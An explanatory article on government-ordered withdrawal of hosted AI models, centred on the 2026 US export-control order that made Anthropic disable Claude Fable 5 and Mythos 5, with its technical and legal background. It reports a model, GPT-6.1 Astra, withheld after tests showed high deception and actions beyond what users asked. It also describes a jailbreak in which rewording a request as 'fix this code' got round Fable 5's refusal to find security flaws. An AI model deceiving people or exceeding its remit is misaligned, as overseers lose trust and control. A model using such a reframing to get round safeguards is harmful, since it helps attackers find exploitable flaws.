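# Government-Ordered Withdrawal of AI Models in an Emergency

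## What is a government-ordered model withdrawal, and what does it switch off?

A government-ordered model withdrawal is an order from a public authority that makes a company end or suspend access to an AI model that people already use. It resembles a product recall, but with most leading AI models the company has nothing to collect. Customers send text over the internet and receive an answer without getting a copy of the model, so the company can just stop the service. The United States did this in effect on 12 June 2026, when an export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

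### How a hosted model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight" models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers or a cloud company's, and sell access over the internet. These are called hosted models.

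When a user types a question, the software sends it to a server, which checks the account, runs the model and returns the answer. Smaller AI systems, known as safety classifiers, may screen the question and the answer and block dangerous ones. Because every answer requires a new request to the server, the provider can end access by having its servers refuse requests for that model. The model's weights stay where they are, and the provider can restore the service by having the servers accept requests again.

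People can usually reach a popular model through many routes, and Fable 5 was available through most of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own routes, which include the Claude.ai chat service, the programming tool Claude Code and the Claude Platform, a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests. Anthropic controls these directly. They came back first when service resumed on 1 July, and cloud customers waited longer.

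Cloud companies resell the model, and who has to act in a withdrawal depends on how they resell it. At launch, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 in two forms. Anthropic itself operated "Claude Platform on AWS", while Amazon handled billing and login. Amazon Bedrock kept customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure and was first available in Northern Virginia and Stockholm (Channy, 2026). Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off access through Bedrock. In a status notice reproduced in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), by the outage tracker IsDown, Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The American order to Anthropic therefore ended a service in Sweden through Anthropic's commercial request to Amazon.

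The withdrawal also affected products that other firms had built on the model, and many of the people affected had no contract with Anthropic. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had offered Fable 5 in many code editors, on its website and in its phone apps. On 12 June GitHub (2026) suspended the model in all of them and left the other Claude models running. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) described running sessions that failed and new requests that fell back to another model without notice.

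Copies in customers' or government systems are harder to reach. Cloud companies run separate regions for sensitive work. AWS (2026), for example, began selling a later model, Fable 5.1, in its GovCloud (US) region in September 2026. The cloud company still owns such a region and can close access there as it can elsewhere. But if a partner or an agency holds the weights on its own isolated machines, the provider cannot stop that copy from its own servers, and whoever runs the machines must switch it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore urged developers to keep records of who has full access to a model and where each copy runs.

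### What keeps working

A withdrawal does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed an open-weight release, he said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV.

A withdrawal also does not undo the model's earlier answers. Code that the model wrote last week still runs, and a dangerous document that it produced still exists. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained the design of a new pathogen. Disabling the account may contain the incident if the design has not spread beyond that user. Once the user has circulated it widely, tighter access can no longer contain that incident and only helps to prevent the next one.

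Other models stay available too, including the same provider's older ones. Anthropic tested several after the June order and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that had concerned the government. Anthropic opposed the order and had an interest in that result, but the same reasoning applies to any withdrawal. A determined user loses the difference in capability between the withdrawn model and the best available substitute. That difference may be large if the model is far ahead of its rivals, but it is close to nothing for a task that a dozen models can do.

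### The range of measures

Full withdrawal is the bluntest of several measures a provider can take. The standard list comes from *Deployment corrections*, a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed the idea of preparing for incidents in advance from cybersecurity, and drew heavily on an earlier catalogue of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues. They worried that testing before release would miss some dangers, and that users would find ways to make a model more capable than its testers had seen. They wrote mainly for AI companies, but also urged regulators and standard-setting bodies to help define a common industry approach. They left out open-weight models, for which they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

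O'Brien and colleagues list five types of measures: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on particular uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on this list, describes the measures as a spectrum. The table arranges them roughly from mildest to most severe and adds country blocks and fallbacks to older models as separate steps, which O'Brien and colleagues discuss but do not list as categories.

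| Measure | What the provider does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Bars particular users or groups | Full service for everyone else |
| Limiting use | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | The same model in smaller quantities |
| Disabling a capability | Filters dangerous answers, or cuts off web browsing and other tools | Ordinary uses |
| Blocking a country | Refuses connections that appear to come from there | Service elsewhere |
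| Falling back to an older model | Sends requests to a predecessor | Most tasks, with weaker results |
| Full shutdown | Takes the model off the market for everyone | Other models |

This ordering is only approximate. A very low cap on prompts could hurt a business more than a move to last year's model would. Providers can also combine measures. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, and the company responds by keeping the model on for safety-critical customers and moving everyone else to the previous generation. Shutdown can mean removing a model from sale, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the weights and associated systems. Only the last is hard to reverse.

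Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a finer tool, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) or a company's whole account. It is meant to stop an agent that misbehaves, which is a different problem from ending a service that works as designed. The article also notes that no single button can shut down a powerful AI system, because it runs across many machines.

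Milder measures tend to require more information. To suspend the right accounts, a provider has to know who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who use the model through someone else's application may be hard to identify without identity checks and data-sharing. A full shutdown requires none of this information, so it is the easy choice for a company under time pressure.

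It is also the choice most likely to hurt customers. Early withdrawals did little harm because few other products depended on the models yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues feared that as models spread into other firms' software, companies would grow less willing to withdraw them, because a sudden stop could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. They advised companies to agree in advance with safety-critical customers on a substitute, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff.

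### Orders, blocks, bans, requests and company decisions

Several government actions can look alike to a user who sees an error. An order to the provider binds the company that runs the model and can close every access route the company controls. In a network block, a government tells internet carriers in its territory to stop traffic to the provider's addresses. The servers keep running, users in other countries are unaffected, and someone who routes traffic through another country may still get in. In technical terms, OpenAI's blocking of Italy in 2023 belongs with orders to the provider, since OpenAI itself turned Italian users away.

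A purchasing ban covers only what public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, may buy or use. Private customers can keep using the model. A company faces no legal penalty for refusing an informal request, but it may find refusal difficult if it wants government contracts or licences. If the company complies, there may be no written order for a court to examine.

Companies also stop models voluntarily. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model promised a large advance on GPT-6 Astra, released that September, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety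 systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). No authority had ordered the cancellation, and it was not strictly a withdrawal, because the public had never had the model and no customer's work depended on it.

Routine retirement is also a company decision, and it shows what customers normally expect. At the end of July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop several models from Copilot on 1 September and named a replacement for each. In its model documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promised an end-of-life date no earlier than 9 June 2027, but the June order took effect three days after the model launched.

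### Export controls and sanctions

An export control requires a government licence to send an item or a technology abroad, or to a foreign person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement for a stated export with immediate effect. *Frontier model offline by official order* (Chizhik, 2026) explains that an export-control order on online software may require the provider to block access. Such an order does not formally require the provider to cut off domestic users. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*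 (2026) notes that the June order covered foreign nationals and did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Sanctions forbid dealings with named persons, companies, sectors or countries. Most American sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Treasury Department administers them. Export controls limit who may receive a particular technology, but sanctions can cover almost anything sold to a sanctioned customer, from bank transfers to software updates. Because a provider risks a penalty if it serves a sanctioned customer by mistake, but usually only a complaint if it turns away a lawful one, companies often cut off more users or functions than the law requires. Export controls also encourage this over-compliance.

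### Five yardsticks

Governments have cut off other technologies before, and five yardsticks allow a comparison between those cases and an AI model.

Speed is the time from the decision to act until use has stopped. This includes the time before the company receives its letter and any time resellers need to close their services after the provider has closed its own. Precision is how closely the users or functions cut off match those the order was meant to cut off. A cutoff can stop a hospital from using the model while failing to stop a well-prepared attacker. Durability covers both how long an order stays in force and how long it remains effective. These can differ widely, since an order may still be in force after rival models have made it pointless.

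Collateral harm is the loss to people and organisations that the order did not target. It often results from poor precision, but its size depends on whether those affected have a substitute ready. Evasion is continued use of the withdrawn service, or of its capabilities, by those the order was meant to stop. It includes using a false location or a borrowed account, and switching to a rival model that can do the same job, even if the switch is legal.

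## What happened when the United States ordered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safety classifiers blocked cybersecurity requests that looked harmful or ambiguous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations use its strongest cybersecurity models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

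Glasswing had already strained relations with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme opened in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 12 American partners, then added about 40 more American software companies. The administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

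In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release date and heard no objection.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon resells Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way past one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described the method in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts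 that tested the repairs.

Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same repair request to locate weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon notified Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also said he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

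An administration official said that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further detail. Anthropic did not take them down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's calls.

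The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes its central demand that Anthropic get a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. He cited laws on civilian technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed this restriction. Some lawyers doubted from the start that those laws apply to a hosted model.

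### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

On its face, the order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule treats giving a French engineer in Boston access to Fable 5 as an export, just as if the engineer were in Paris. Neither an internet connection nor a billing address reveals a person's nationality, and a company account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities.

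The rule also covered Anthropic's own staff. Many are foreign nationals, and the company could not lawfully let them use or work on the models without a licence. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for one, but the restriction took effect at once. Any mistake could have brought criminal penalties. The full shutdown cut off more people than the order named, but Anthropic had no narrower way to comply quickly.

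### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, who used to be the administration's AI czar and now co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised the post. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

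Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier quarrels with the administration, including one with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks wrote that he pieced this account together from conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

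In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt almost all releases by leading AI companies.

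In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws. The result was even stronger for the exploit, as Anthropic named eight other models that could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, including its own smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris thought the Amazon researchers had only made requests that defenders make every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. The White House seemed to have been alarmed that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. Security teams use such code to understand a weakness, and attackers can use it as a blueprint. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)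 that only the Mythos models could go on to build a complete attack without human help, and that Amazon had not claimed Fable 5 could do so.

The evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's method exposed. The comparison was Anthropic's own, but the signatories of the open letter also said that other models could do the same work, and the government has not published a test that contradicts them. Officials had a broader worry, however. One told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, a small breach in Fable 5's safeguards mattered because of the abilities those safeguards restricted. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's paper had convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks were close. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a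 universal jailbreak eventually. The government's case therefore depended on a forecast about future jailbreaks, which a comparison with Haiku 4.5 cannot settle.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to the warning. Both accept that the government asked for action before it sent the letter and that Anthropic left the models running. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said promptly fixing the problem or pausing the models would have avoided the order. People on Anthropic's side say the company had no sign before Friday that the government saw the release as a threat. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so by that afternoon withdrawing the models was in practice the only way to comply.

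Two further claims about motive remain unresolved. Semafor reported that the White House also acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made matters worse because the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

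On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked for several details that were missing from the order: when the government had first raised its concern, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

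### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but later resumed with different participants. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, and that this change reduced friction. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

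Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick cleared it for more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, which named the approved organisations in an annex and extended the clearance to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Those organisations no longer had to sort their staff by nationality, the problem that had forced the general shutdown. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

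On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Two weeks earlier, an official had said that other companies' models were not a national security threat.

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Some former users of Mythos 5 did not regain access immediately. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

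### The terms of return

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

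The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Fable 5 already had this problem at launch. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, creating what it called a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only low-risk tasks. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had entered this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The new classifier did block the specific technique, but as she predicted, it also refuses more of the work that defenders do.

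The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. The order may still have been reasonable, since strong safeguards can fail, but the testers' view suggests that officials acted before they had a full technical assessment.

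Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
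- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises extended work that Anthropic said it had done with federal testers for nearly two years. An executive order of 2 June had already set out a process for giving the government early access to powerful models.

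The two sides had argued over whether the jailbreak was serious without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic therefore began drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts considerably |
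| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work, but it would probably score high on discoverability, because Moussouris published the key phrase within days. Anthropic promised immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks, but its first outline set no score at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should order it to. Such a scale would have helped with the dispute over what Amazon had found, but less with the officials'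 forecast of worse jailbreaks.

The agreement did not resolve the underlying dispute. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and called for regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

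### Customers and defenders

Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most had been able to use it for only three days, which limited the damage. The research firm Forrester judged that businesses had not yet built the model deeply into their work, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent study of the cutoff's effect on Anthropic's market share. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access. They could still use Opus 4.8.

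Cyber defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 had no close substitute. Defense One (2026) reports that Glasswing included roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them operators of critical infrastructure, while Wingrove and Metz put the figure at about 200 firms in early June, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia. The organisations on Lutnick's list waited two weeks for clearance, and the others waited longer.

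The order also cut off the NSA's red teams, which attack friendly systems to find their weaknesses and had used Mythos through Glasswing, according to an official whose account Defense One relayed. If The Washington Post's earlier report is also right, the NSA had pressed for controls that ended its own teams' access.

The open letter argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with the signatories' other claim, that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at these tasks. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, defenders could use it too. The two claims are easier to reconcile for Mythos 5, which could do things that the substitutes could not.

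### Allied governments

The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, so the foreign users who newly lost access were largely in friendly countries. On 14 June, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

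Other European politicians talked mainly about dependence. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called Britain's own AI capability the central question for the country's defence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) described the cutoff as a significant step towards making such interruptions normal.

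Europe had few quick options. On 3 June, before the order, the European Commission had published a package of measures on technological independence, including a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest AI developer, trailed the American companies. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should join an expensive race at all and favoured smaller, more efficient models. The cutoff strengthened an existing argument for independence but did not produce agreement on how to achieve it.

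The partial clearance of 26 June added to the frustration because it covered American institutions but gave foreign governments and companies no date for regaining access. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies resented their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

### Did customers switch to other models?

The best data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets more than 8 million users, most of them engineers, switch freely among hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* found that Anthropic's share of the tokens (small pieces of text) processed through OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch and shutdown to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from about zero to 6.7%. The study concluded that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

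Its own figures support a weaker conclusion. The launch of Fable 5 had lifted Anthropic's share from 19.1% the week before, and the fall from that earlier level was only 1.5 percentage points. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more tokens in late June than in the week before the launch. The daily figures also point to the release of GLM-5.2, rather than the shutdown, as the trigger for GLM's rise. GLM's traffic stayed below its usual level for three days after the shutdown, then jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a strong coding model released with open weights at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The cutoff may have made developers more willing to try it.

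Lower prices had been drawing American companies to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones and had taken more than 30% of American companies' OpenRouter traffic every week since early February. By the last week of June, Chinese models were processing 78% more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. That article attributes part of the surge to fear of further government action, but its main corporate example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was responding to rising fees. Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi and, with other measures, cut its AI spending nearly in half.

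## Which US laws let the government take a model offline quickly?

The government could act quickly in June 2026 because export-control law let one official privately impose a licence requirement on one company, effective the same day. But export controls formally cover only foreign users, and Americans lost access as a side effect. No existing federal law clearly lets an official order an American company to stop serving an American model to Americans within hours. A few older laws might allow such an order in wartime, and a court could issue one, but more slowly.

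### How an "is informed" letter works

ECRA covers exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually puts items on a public list, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item by sending an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that these letters avoid the usual procedure of publishing a proposed rule and waiting for public comments.

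BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly before June, mostly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, those letters required licences for sales to specific customers, often in China, that might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A public rule often followed. The Anthropic letter was the same kind of order but covered every foreign national.

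BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

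The licence requirement was to last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for a licence through an online portal, but one of the rules that Lutnick cited requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

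The rule with the presumption of refusal, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is meant to keep American items away from certain foreign military-intelligence agencies. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* says BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia or an embargoed country such as Iran. The same applies to an unacceptable risk of "diversion", where an acceptable customer receives an item and passes it on.

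The government's best argument for a worldwide order is the risk of diversion, because a ban on Chinese customers alone would be easy to get around. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore or borrow one from a student in Boston. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A rule that covers every foreigner and every purpose is also hard to describe as a control on "specific exports".

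The definition of a military-intelligence "end use" is also narrow. It covers developing, making, running or repairing items on the US Munitions List, and certain other military items, to support a military-intelligence agency. Writing attack software for such an agency might qualify, but a French bank checking its own code would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

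Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA about emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits the speed of the order well because, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, Congress told the Commerce Secretary to control such technology, including through "interim controls" such as informing a person that an export requires a licence.

The Secretary's power to impose interim controls, however, applies to technology that the government has identified through a regular process involving several departments. That process must include a public comment period and consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would slow its spread. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether the department had followed this process. Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not, at least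 for these two models. The government could reply that interim controls exist for cases where the full process would take too long. But the statute applies interim controls to technology already "identified", so a court that accepted this argument would be skipping a step that the statute appears to require.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A company needs an export licence only if it is exporting something. Lutnick treated the models as the controlled item and foreigners' use of them as the export, and Mayer Brown considers both steps new. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

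The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any transmission of an item out of the United States, so sending the weights to a server abroad would count. This may have happened with Fable 5. Amazon Bedrock offered the model from Stockholm, and if Amazon ran it on machines there, a copy of the weights had left the country.

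But a control on weights alone would barely affect customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that it would instead affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of those who would have to repair the safeguards.

The deemed-export rule applies to foreign employees only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. The law then treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

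An engineer who can open the files containing the weights fits this rule reasonably well. A customer does not, because typing a question and seeing an answer doesn't reveal the model's weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is the theoretical possibility of access to technology.

BIS had also told companies for years that selling cloud computing was not exporting. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS wrote that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. BIS (2014) answered a company's question about online stores where customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. Mayer Brown counts three such opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and says the industry relied on them to treat remote use of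 software as outside export law. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

BIS wrote those opinions about ordinary computing and software, long before a hosted program could write attack code on request. An agency can change its interpretation, but the regulations must support the change. The government could make at least two arguments for a new interpretation.

In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If a rival can rebuild much of a model from its answers, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

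Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, which a computer produces from programmers' human-readable source code and then runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer one. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it is a good reason to limit or investigate a customer who sends millions of them, but not to cut off someone who sends ten.

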